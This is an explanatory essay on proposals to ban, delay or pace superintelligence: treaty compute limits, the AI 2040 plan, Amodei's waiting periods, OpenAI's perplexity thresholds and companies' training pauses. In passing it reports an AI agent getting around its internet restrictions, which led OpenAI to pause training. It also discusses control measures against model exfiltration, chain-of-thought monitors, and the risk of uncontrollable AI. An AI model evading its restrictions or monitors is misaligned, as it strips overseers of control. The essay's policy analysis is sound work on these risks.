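In an open letter published about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't agree quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

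No leading laboratory paused, and no government required one to. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. Eliezer Yudkowsky had refused to sign because he thought six months was far too short, and he argued in Time magazine for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. In May the heads of the leading companies signed the one-sentence warning about extinction, which did not commit them to any action.

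Later proposals for a ban or a long delay tie its end to conditions, not to a fixed number of months.

### One sentence and two conditions

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a much shorter text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories want superintelligence banned until two conditions are met: a broad consensus among scientists that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and strong support from the public. They include Geoffrey Hinton, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). At least 71,390 people have signed, 5,000 of them through a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

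The variety of signatories suggests that the worry crosses party lines, but they might still disagree about what a law should say or when to repeal it. Someone who signed out of fear for jobs might want to keep the ban long after someone who feared extinction was ready to lift it.

The statement provides no test for either condition. It doesn't define a scientific consensus or name anyone to judge the science. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences. In it, 38 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at everything. Most respondents evidently gave a lower figure, but hardly anyone would call these results a consensus that superintelligence is safe.

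Evidence that a superintelligence would be safe would also be hard to get under a ban. Nobody would build one, so scientists would have to judge its safety from theory and from weaker systems. They would first need a theory good enough to rely on, which physicists had before the Trinity test but alignment researchers still lack. Supporters of a ban can reply that people should have this knowledge before they build a superintelligence. But if people can get it only by building one, the condition for lifting the ban can never be met.

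It would be a useful sign if people who had called the project too dangerous changed their minds, because a company can more easily hire scientists who already agree with it than resolve its critics' doubts. Even then, scientists might trust one developer and not another, because the condition concerns how a developer *will* build superintelligence as well as whether it can be built safely.

If lifting the ban requires public support, there is a question of which public has to give it. The problem Häggström identifies with individual vetoes also applies to countries, because if every electorate had to agree, any one of them could keep the ban in place forever.

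### What a ban would forbid

Scher and his co-authors work on governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and in November 2025 they drafted a treaty to put such a prohibition into practice. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to every country. The draft defines superintelligence as any AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, so the main rules limit the number of arithmetic operations a developer may use in training:

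| Operations in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No permission needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Inspectors approve the methods first and can monitor the run |
| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden |

People could keep using existing models but couldn't train them further with more than 10²³ operations. The coalition could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine. It would also presume that anyone who broke the limits was trying to build superintelligence, so a company couldn't excuse itself by saying it only wanted to make a useful product.

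The upper limit is deliberately low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about four times as much training as the limit allows. The draft's commentary compares the limit to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the naval powers scrap ships they already had.

Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at full speed, 16 H100s perform roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would reach the lower limit in a week and the upper one in two years. Real training runs would take longer because they use chips less efficiently. The rule would hardly affect hobbyists, but a secret laboratory would need a very long time or many more chips.

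Better training methods would erode these limits, as they would any cap on chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. A model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would then take

10²⁴ / 3ᵗ

operations after *t* years, which drops to 10²² when *t* is about 4.2. So a little over four years after the treaty began, anyone could train without permission a model as capable as the strongest it had originally allowed. A single invention can also save years at once. By the same estimate the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years' progress.

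The treaty would therefore forbid research that makes general AI more capable or helps people evade the treaty's checks. Scher and colleagues write that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but that they see no alternative here. They expect the rules to affect thousands or tens of thousands of specialists and to do little harm outside AI. The harm within the field could be considerable, because safety and capability research overlap. For example, training models on human ratings began partly as alignment research, but it also made chatbots good enough to sell.

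The ban could end once alignment researchers had a years-long record of solving problems and agreed on methods that work for superintelligence. Scher and colleagues suggest two further conditions: strong controls on misuse and a single development project under global monitoring. These conditions are more specific than the public statement, but governments would still have to decide when they were met. In the draft, changes need the consent of an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, so either country could keep the ban in place by itself.

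Scher and colleagues think the halt might last decades. They accept that five years could reduce the risk substantially, but they would prepare for the longer halt because nobody knows how hard alignment is.

The treaty mostly leaves existing models alone because its drafters wanted to stop before anyone had trained an AI that could do much of AI research itself. After that point, they say, governments would also have to control how people run models, which is more invasive. In a November 2026 filing, Anthropic judged that AI-assisted research had reached the company's own threshold, which suggests that this point may be close. A treaty signed now might already need those extra controls.

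### Would a ban last too long, or not long enough?

Critics expect a ban either to collapse or to become permanent, and the draft gives them grounds for both fears. Two rival governments would have to keep trusting the arrangement for decades, and either could veto ending it. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders who suspect a covert project might have to choose between tolerating it and abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence themselves, which would restart the race.

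They also concede that a ban would give up valuable uses of AI and the American lead, and that governments could abuse the power to inspect data centres and watch researchers. They think the present course is more likely than a ban to end in tyranny, because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. This is a good argument against continuing to race, but a weaker one against a slower course with less surveillance.

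Banning or delaying superintelligence may sacrifice fewer benefits than it seems. In the July 2026 80,000 Hours podcast *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo argues that AI frozen at its present ability would still, over twenty years, change the world about as much as the internet did. But a freeze would postpone cures that only more capable systems could find.

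In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a co-author of the treaty cites agreements on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and the phasing out of ozone-destroying chemicals as encouraging but only partial precedents. The speaker also warns against treating the proposal as a normal thing to ask of governments.

### Plan A: superintelligence in 2040

Kokotajlo prefers a long delay to an indefinite ban. He, Thomas Larsen and four co-authors describe how such a delay might work in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a year-by-year story published in July 2026. They call it a recommendation, not a prediction. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a sympathetic review, places it halfway between science fiction and a proposed treaty. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the United States and China hadn't agreed to slow down.

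| Period | What happens |
|---|---|
| Late 2020s | The two countries make a deal and halt all new training for a time |
| Early 2030s | Training resumes under a shared ceiling on capability |
| Mid-2030s | Everyone stops at AI about as able as the best human experts |
| Mid-2030s to 2040 | These systems work on alignment, among many other things |
| About 2040 | AI takes over some final safeguards, and superintelligence follows |

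In Axios' *First look* (2026), Larsen contrasts "maybe a decade or so" of development with "just a single year". The stop in the mid-2030s accounts for much of that difference. In the default forecast, AI goes from surpassing top experts to superintelligence in only two months, and the plan extends that period to about five years.

Under the ceiling, existing companies in both countries keep training models in monitored data centres. The two governments raise the ceiling by the same amount at the same time, so a company that reaches it first has to wait. If a laboratory in San Francisco were a year ahead of one in Hangzhou, its lead would shrink until both reached the ceiling. Kokotajlo wants this to happen because a six-month lead during an intelligence explosion could let one company or government overpower the rest, though at an ordinary pace it couldn't.

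Companies that are behind would catch up partly by reading their rivals' research. Under what the plan calls total research transparency, companies publish how they design, train and align their models, while conversations with customers stay private. Outsiders could then spot a dangerous method, or a model that someone had secretly trained to favour a politician. Companies would not publish the finished models. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, which quotes the scenario at length, gives two main reasons: a covert project could use a published model to start its own intelligence explosion, and anyone could remove the safeguards.

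Even in Kokotajlo's slow decade, the economy would grow faster than in any previous decade. By 2033 it is growing about 85 per cent a year, and governments later cap growth at 100 per cent a year. Only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work by 2036 or 2037, and the rest live on a dividend from what the AI produces. This outcome would largely satisfy people who oppose a delay because they want growth, though most of them would doubt the forecast.

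The alignment work begins without assuming the AI is trustworthy. Astral Codex Ten describes data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AI systems from rival companies watch one another and report anything suspicious to people, and researchers create some misaligned systems to see what they try. Once researchers have models honest enough to help, millions or billions of copies look for ways to make superintelligence safe. If they fail, the halt can continue indefinitely.

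### Why the plan stops at a decade

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and contributed some of the plan's text, gives several reasons for not waiting much longer. The main one is that the deal could collapse. The nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted about three decades before they lapsed in 2026, and the 2015 agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. If a deal is likely to fail eventually, its members should finish their most important work while it holds.

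Hidden chips are another reason to limit any delay. Alexander reports that a covert project using the few chips inspectors missed would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, so the transparent projects should finish before then. Better chips and methods would also let ever smaller laboratories train dangerous systems. Preventing that for long would take harsh policing or a general economic slowdown.

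These arguments are reasonable, but the treaties chosen as examples make collapse look more certain than it is. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, has been in force since 1970. But it requires much less of the great powers than a limit on their own most valuable technology would, so its durability doesn't prove that an AI deal would last.

### Objections to Plan A

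The authors assume that America makes only good decisions, while China and everyone else behave as they think those actors really would. When an interviewer from Lawfare joked that it was convenient to assume a policy would be adopted, Kokotajlo answered that many ambitious plans turn out not to work once someone thinks through what would happen if governments tried them. This is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't show whether a president would choose the plan, and the authors put the chance of something like it happening at only 5 to 20 per cent.

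The AI Futures Project has run about 100 tabletop games in which players act as governments, companies and AI systems. Leaders in these games often let the situation get out of control and then agreed to a shutdown after an alarming incident, usually too late. The players weren't real leaders, so the games are only weak evidence that real leaders wouldn't reach a deal in time.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman thinks the plan avoids the hardest negotiation. It would attract China by offering access to American methods and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to make. Beijing would see a deal that kept America far ahead as containment. The plan's authors reply that it would benefit everyone who fears losing control of AI, or fears that others will control it, except the people who would otherwise end up with the power. They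 expect fierce opposition from the leading AI companies. Kokotajlo now suggests that the United States regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Since much Chinese progress builds on American work, he thinks this would slow both countries. American politicians would still have to risk some of their lead before getting anything in return.

Even with a deal, regulators might not keep up. One critic, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, imagines an Indian company publishing a method that makes its model more pleasant to use. Academics sense that the model has also become smarter, but no benchmark confirms it. The American regulator has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined over a different issue, an offshore data centre that is harming fish. By the time the regulator raises the method with India, European and American companies have copied it, and nobody wants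 a diplomatic crisis over a slightly better chatbot. The critic doubts that this kind of regulation could slow research by more than half.

This objection is stronger than its comic tone suggests. The plan would require companies to publish their research results, in the hope that they would then do less research. But scientists like to publish, and a company may profit from a discovery before others can copy it. Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the plan, has since accepted that most of the slowdown will have to come from regulation, so the plan relies on the officials the critic doubts.

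Publication could also spread a method so efficient that a superintelligence would need very few chips. Another commenter therefore wants secrecy, with security clearances for researchers and criminal penalties for sharing advanced ideas. One of the plan's authors answered that silencing researchers would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to stricter rules if governments would support them. Secrecy is also a problem because, if only Washington and Beijing knew the method, each could run it on hidden chips without the other finding out.

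Scher and colleagues also worry about the plan's reliance on AI to align AI. Their 2025 paper argued that the first systems able to do alignment research may be neither aligned nor controllable, and that systems weak enough to control may be unable to solve the problem. Kokotajlo doesn't dismiss the danger, but he thinks even a decade probably wouldn't be enough if people had to do all the research themselves. If something like Plan A happens, he still puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 per cent, and compares it to playing Russian roulette with everyone.

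The permission to extend the halt is an important safeguard, but using it would require governments to maintain an indefinite pause, which the plan was meant to avoid, while billions of expert-level AI systems were already at work.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, objects to how many chips the plan would allow. It lets countries build many new data centres, so if the deal collapsed, the accumulated chips would make the next race even faster. The plan addresses this by putting those data centres where the rival country could destroy them. Davidson would rather restrict new chips and let AI methods improve. Kokotajlo calls this "a very reasonable alternative", but says that people can destroy chips and can't uninvent an algorithm. Plentiful chips would also let companies use safer designs that need, say, ten times as much compute.

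### A decade or a century?

*AI 2040* says an outright shutdown, which it calls Plan S, could collapse within about ten years even if it were well run. People who prefer a shutdown think this is too pessimistic about whether countries would stick to it. Kokotajlo would consider supporting one if it proved the more stable option.

An invented example shows how much depends on this. Take Kokotajlo's 15 per cent risk for Plan A. Suppose a shutdown that lasted until people were ready carried a 5 per cent risk, and one that collapsed led to a race with a 60 per cent risk. If *c* is the chance of collapse, the total risk from a shutdown is

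5(1 − *c*) + 60*c* = 5 + 55*c* per cent.

The shutdown is safer than Plan A only if *c*, the chance that the shutdown collapses, is below about 18 per cent. Halving the risk from the race after a collapse, to 30 per cent, would make the shutdown safer at any *c* up to 40 per cent.

Destroying the means of making chips might achieve that. The critic who imagined the Indian company suggests that the great powers dismantle their most advanced chip factories, the machines inside them and much of the existing stock of chips. If the treaty then failed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild, during which they could negotiate another. Officials could also police factories more easily than ideas. One of the plan's authors thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried about hidden chips. A secret project with 100,000 chips might gain a decisive advantage in a world without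 chip factories, but would gain little in a world full of advanced AI. The critic expects spies to find such a project, and notes that chips probably wear out after about five years.

The two camps also disagree about what a long delay would be for. The critic hopes that a century might make the great powers as friendly as France and Germany have become since 1926. Others would use the time to raise human intelligence, perhaps through genetic engineering, so that wiser people could decide whether to build superintelligence. Kokotajlo answers that greatly raising everyone's intelligence would take at least 40 years even if everything went extremely quickly, and probably far longer. He also points out that many of the people racing to build superintelligence are already very clever.

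## How could development be slowed without being stopped?

Pacing would let AI companies keep training stronger models as long as safety work kept up. It requires less of governments than a ban that has to hold for decades. Dario Amodei made the fullest case for it in two essays, from September and November 2026.

### Three steps

In September, Amodei proposed that every frontier company admit *embedded evaluators*, outside experts who would work inside the company with much the same access as employees. They would check whether the company follows its own safety rules, report incidents, and examine both how it trains models and the finished products. He took the idea from banking, where regulators sometimes station supervisors alongside the staff. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI*, the evaluators could publish their findings independently, with limited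 exceptions for confidentiality and security.

Amodei considers this the key step because the other two depend on it. A company's rivals can't see whether it has kept a promise to delay a training run, but someone stationed in its offices can.

His second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Rivals who agree to hold back their products may break competition law, so he wants governments to help arrange the talks and grant narrow exemptions. The third step is to coordinate with authoritarian governments, especially China, while the United States keeps its controls on chip exports. The steps need not come in that order.

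Amodei would spend the extra time on alignment, testing, *interpretability* (research into what happens inside a model) and what he calls operational excellence. Operational excellence covers monitoring, the isolation of agents and the quality of training data.

Amodei prefers checkpoints to a fixed delay. Once a model reached a certain level of ability, its developer would need evidence that it had particular safety properties before taking it further. The delay would last until the company solved its safety problems, whether that took a month or much longer. If alignment turns out to be very hard, this approach becomes a pause with no end date, although Amodei opposes pauses.

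### Five principles for a law

On 30 November, Amodei outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier. He thinks a single careless company could endanger the public, so compliance would be compulsory, as it is in aviation and medicine. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and the Japanese site Mynavi News give the details of his five principles:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, as well as before a release. They would also disclose serious incidents.
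2. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, national security and loss of control. Officials could block a release, a training run or internal use.
3. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
4. A much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before anyone could use it to improve later models. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
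5. Officials could block the training or deployment of a model that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security.

The attack on Hugging Face came from an internal test, so a law that covered only released models would not have applied to it. Amodei's first two principles would cover such tests. He also prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power, which gradually become useless as training methods improve. But he proposes no values for the thresholds and leaves that decision to an agency.

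The federal law would be a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and obeying it wouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees on both points. He is less sure that the rest of the law would have any force, because a company could write a risk assessment that satisfied it and revealed little. He says Anthropic already has one safety framework for a California law and another that it treats as the real one.

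Mowshowitz also thinks companies have given evaluators less than the full access they promised, because they have trade secrets to protect. METR's heavily redacted autumn review of Anthropic is an example. A law would have to define both what evaluators may see and what they may publish.

### What a waiting period does

Amodei compares the fourth principle to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The principle would give people time to study each new model before it helped build the next, and so keep self-improvement from accelerating out of control.

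An invented example shows how this works. Suppose the first generation of a model takes 180 days to build, and each later one takes half as long because better AI does the research. Ten generations take 180 + 90 + 45 + …, or about 360 days, and a thousand would take hardly any longer. If each generation also has to wait *w* days before it can work on its successor, *n* generations take

360 × (1 − ½ⁿ) + *wn* days.

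The first part can never exceed 360. The second grows by *w* with every generation, so the total no longer converges. The table gives the number of days until each generation may work on the next, with 75 days as the middle of Amodei's range:

| Generations | No wait | 14-day wait | 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 194 | 255 |
| 5 | 349 | 419 | 724 |
| 10 | 360 | 500 | 1,110 |
| 20 | 360 | 640 | 1,860 |

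A fixed wait between generations has more effect as development speeds up. A 14-day wait adds only 8 per cent to the time needed for the first generation, but it more than doubles the time for the fifth, which takes just over 11 days to build. Eventually nearly all of the time is spent waiting, so a company gets about 26 generations a year with a 14-day wait but fewer than five with a 75-day wait. Two weeks is a short time to study a system whose worst behaviour may appear only after it has worked for days.

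These totals are too optimistic, though, because they assume that all work on the next generation stops during the wait. Amodei's rule would restrict only the new model, so people and older models could keep working. If every generation needs the same amount of work and each model works twice as fast as the one before, older models would finish the fourth generation in 45 days, before the third had completed its 75-day wait. The tenth would then be free to work on its successor after about 620 days instead of 1,110. The total still wouldn't converge, because research could go no faster than models at least 75 days old allowed. But the time between generations would keep shrinking unless a law restricted older models too.

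Exemptions could weaken the rule further. Anthropic is trying a version that, for 14 days, bars a newly trained model from research aimed at making future models more capable but allows work on safety, security and alignment. But an engineer who asks the new model to repair a monitoring system might learn how to run training more cheaply. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary by a software developer, points out that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety. Amodei suggests that evaluators could judge this, but he doesn't say that anyone will check whether Anthropic keeps to the 14 days or record which jobs used the model.

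A company could also avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps. Amodei's legal wait would apply only to a model *much* more capable than existing ones. If that meant a gain of ten points on some index, five upgrades of nine points each would add 45 points without triggering a wait. Lawmakers could prevent this by counting the total gain since the last wait. But then a company allowed only five generations a year would have a reason to make each one as large as possible, and large jumps are harder to study.

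Anthropic's version covers any model that "advances the frontier", however slightly. But a company that had fallen behind could improve greatly on its last model without advancing the frontier.

### OpenAI's limits

Hours after Amodei's second essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, a short statement by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. They proposed two principles for shared standards. The first is a limit on how far superintelligence may exceed people. The second would let developers pass each in a series of capability thresholds only after showing that their safeguards were good enough.

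The limit goes further than anything in Amodei's outline. His law would let a model advance as long as safety advanced with it. Altman and Brockman would keep some limit even on a perfectly aligned system, because people might be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. They would raise the limit as safety methods improved and as people became more capable. They leave society to decide how much smarter than people AI should be. Altman called this "a very deep question" in a post reprinted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

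OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on *monitorability*, meaning how reliably people can monitor what a model does. This is a sensible place to begin because most other safeguards rely on somebody noticing misbehaviour, and OpenAI has found its models harder to monitor as they become more capable. In an essay on 22 November, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described developers stopping at an agreed limit until they reached a milestone, such as having a successor to the monitors that now read a model's chain of thought.

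He didn't define that successor further. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, notes that he also didn't say how to measure the milestone or who would verify it. The November statement is no more specific about enforcement and leaves the role of governments open, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Until someone settles these details, a company could accept both principles without changing what it does.

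### Measuring capability by perplexity

To decide when a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI would rely partly on perplexity. A language model handles text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then

log-perplexity = the average of −log *p* over all the tokens in a test text.

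Perplexity is *e* raised to the log-perplexity, if the logarithms are natural, and lower scores are better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, the same as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists some of the scores Pachocki released. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. A later model, which scored about 0.76, began to answer open questions in mathematics one after another. Pachocki expects more new abilities between scores of 0.70 and 0.68, but he doesn't know what they will be.

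Perplexity has one clear advantage over a cap on computing power because it will probably reflect improvements from better training methods as well as from more chips. A METR employee made this argument in a personal comment that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

The most serious weakness is that perplexity measures only the first stage of training. Teaching a model to reason in steps makes it far more capable but doesn't lower its perplexity. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's perplexity scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of the company's progress between the two models. OpenAI therefore wants to combine perplexity with other tests, which would have to detect the progress that perplexity misses.

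Comparing companies is also difficult because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of one quarter, for a log-perplexity of 1.39. Another splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of one half. It predicts the whole word equally well (½ × ½ = ¼), but its log-perplexity is 0.69 because the measure is averaged over tokens. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft suggests measuring the error per byte of text instead. Microsoft has published a score of 0.819 for one of its models, which is comparable with OpenAI's because both companies used the same tokens and test data. Other companies can't make this comparison because the data comes from OpenAI's private code. Outsiders can't verify the scores either.

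Nobody knows the lowest possible score either, though it must be above zero because some text is unpredictable even to a perfect reader. If the floor were 0.60, an improvement from 0.70 to 0.65 would remove half of the avoidable error, while one from 0.99 to 0.94 would remove only about an eighth. Regulators who spaced their thresholds evenly might therefore allow much larger leaps in ability as scores approached the floor. Pachocki also stresses that it wasn't obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which score.

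### What the companies have held back

OpenAI has paused some of its work twice. On 18 August, according to Axios, the company announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

The September pause was broader. After an agent got around its internet restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI stopped the training run involved. Within days it said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. It set no date for resuming and said it first had to be confident in additional safeguards. Altman and Brockman say the pause put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage, and they want shared standards partly because they couldn't tell whether other companies were being as careful. By the end of November, OpenAI had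 a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

Anthropic has postponed its next frontier model's *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. It moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security by then. Amodei says no incident prompted the decision. Smaller internal research continues, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. The company has also held back the general release of some frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

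During the delay, Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to security, alignment and monitoring, with more than 100 to follow, and has fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. But it has kept selling new models, releasing Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, with Mythos 5.2 available only to vetted organisations.

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company three months ahead would give up half its lead by delaying six weeks. But the gain in safety depends on what the staff achieve in that time, and Anthropic alone decides when they have achieved enough. It describes these measures as experiments, so it can also drop them.

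### More computing for the public

Mark Zuckerberg has also suggested spending most computing power on serving people instead of on AI self-improvement. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, proposed a specific target for this in Townhall. He cites an estimate that frontier developers use less than 40 per cent of their computing power to run models for useful work. He wants each of them to promise at least 75 per cent for businesses, researchers and the public, with a special effort to cure cancer. The evaluators that companies agreed to admit under September's White House accord would check the figures.

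This would slow research without a new agency, and the public would benefit at once. But the effect could wear off quickly. Suppose a company now uses 60 of its 100 units of computing power for research, and the rule limits research to 25% of the total. If its total supply doubles every year, research will have 60 units again after about 15 months. A lasting slowdown would need a limit on the amount of computing power used for research, or a share that keeps shrinking.

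The categories are also hard to enforce. A research agent that helps design the next Claude runs on the same kind of chip as one that helps a customer design a drug. Evaluators would have to ask who was using the model and for what, and a company could sell computing time to a partner that did the company's research. Still, a company that earns more from serving the public has less reason to put all its resources into the next model, and Thayer says Meta has already made the pledge.

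### Is it enough?

*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog, somewhere near the edge of the Grand Canyon. In September, Häggström thought Amodei was proposing to slow down to 50, but he changed that to 85 after learning of the 14-day wait. He supposes that AI would need six more generations to reach a critical level once recursive self-improvement takes off, so the waits would total only 84 days.

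Amodei accepts that Anthropic's own wait, which he says may lengthen, is much shorter than the one he wants the law to require. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI calls even the proposed legal waits "too fast" in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), and thinks nothing in the essay would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. The invented figures above support him on acceleration, since even with a 75-day wait included, the three generations take 255, 165 and 120 days. Amodei's thresholds could stop a model however fast it arrived, but only if officials set them low enough and could tell when a model had crossed one.

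Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that officials could judge which models are safe to approve. They argue that scientists don't know how to determine what a model might do in future, so case-by-case approval would let companies continue dangerous development with official permission. This is a serious objection to the second and fifth principles, but a weaker one to the waiting period, which applies whether or not a model passes its tests.

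Amodei opposes stopping altogether. He argues that authoritarian states might then build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe development is possible. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone. If he would, his real objection is that rivals might not stop. Otherwise, he needs a better argument that the systems can be made safe.

A law may also come too late. Amodei thinks AI could soon be able to build its successor without people, yet the speed limit he proposes has no bill text or sponsor. He admits that legislation takes time, and he wants companies to set standards together in the meantime.

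### Who gains from the rules?

*Regulatory capture* happens when an industry shapes the rules that govern it to suit itself. Tech Trenches suggests something like this may be happening, because a company that has just raised $81 billion can easily pay for testing, evaluators and a three-month wait, while a newcomer approaching the frontier has the same obligations and much less money. Zuckerberg, who opposed an industry-wide slowdown in September, has warned of a "cartel".

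In August, Fortune (2026) reported Amodei's answer that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help their smaller competitors. He said many of the laws it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or small training budgets. An exemption protects a small company only while it stays small, so it doesn't fully answer the criticism. But a waiting period doesn't require companies to buy anything. It delays them all by the same number of days, and a rival just behind the leader may gain from it.

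Anthropic's lobbying is harder to defend. In October, Politico reported on a draft bill the company had been promoting in Congress. Under the draft, the government could have halted a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Two days after the report, an Anthropic policy official said the company would revise that part. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI agrees with much of Amodei's essay but thinks Anthropic will keep opposing strong laws in practice. He proposes a good test: somebody should write the bill Amodei describes and ask Anthropic to support it publicly. Amodei has said he will make such legislation one of his top priorities.

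Critics also question the timing. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and announced the delay 11 days later, although on 26 October its prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. The shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the essay, WPXI reported. But an index provider was adding the company to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy, so the rise doesn't prove that investors welcomed the slowdown. Tech Trenches concedes that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the delay is probably genuine.

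A commercial motive wouldn't make the proposals wrong, since a company can profit from a rule that also makes people safer. But it is a good reason not to let Anthropic define the thresholds or decide when it has met them. There is also some evidence against the simplest version of the charge. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's plan, reports that Google has released four frontier models since mid-October. A company that slows down on its own while a rival releases models at that pace takes a commercial risk.

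The same article quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who is more worried about the regulators. He complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would have the power to switch it off. An agency that can block any frontier model could favour companies with friends in government, or delay a model because a president disliked its answers. Amodei wants officials to follow clear procedures when they block a model, and he would let states set stricter rules, but neither measure would remove a bad regulator. Lawmakers could reduce the danger by letting companies appeal to a court and making the agency publish its reasons. They could also rely more on fixed waits, which leave officials less to decide than capability thresholds do, although Amodei would let an agency extend the waits.

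## Could a slowdown be agreed, checked and enforced?

Amodei's waits and Kokotajlo's ceiling would both fail if an important rival ignored them. To slow down together, companies and governments would have to agree on a limit, let one another check compliance, and ensure that cheaters lose more than they gain. Sceptics often say that nobody has ever managed this with a valuable technology.

### Technologies that people held back

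In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts disputed that people always build a technology once it is possible and valuable. She listed fields that she thought people had slowed drastically out of caution or ethical concern, including nuclear power, geoengineering, human cloning and much of medicine. In medicine, for example, American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

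Small obstacles can be enough to delay a valuable technology. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses were killing hundreds of thousands of Americans. Grace concluded that people make real choices about technology and that economic forces are weaker than most people think. She added that a slowdown might not even need a treaty, because developers would have no reason to build superintelligence if they came to believe it would destroy them.

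Her list refutes the claim that restraint never happens. But she collected cases of restraint without counting the technologies that people feared and built anyway, and she guessed at the economic value of the ones held back. In most of her cases, a national regulator or court could punish anyone who broke the rules. Whether AI could also be restrained depends on what made restraint possible in other cases.

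In July 1974, a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, in case an altered microbe escaped and caused disease. The voluntary halt lasted about seven months, until some 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced it with graded rules. Riskier experiments needed stronger containment, and the most dangerous remained off limits. The US National Institutes of Health issued similar guidelines in 1976, then loosened them as the feared accidents did not happen.

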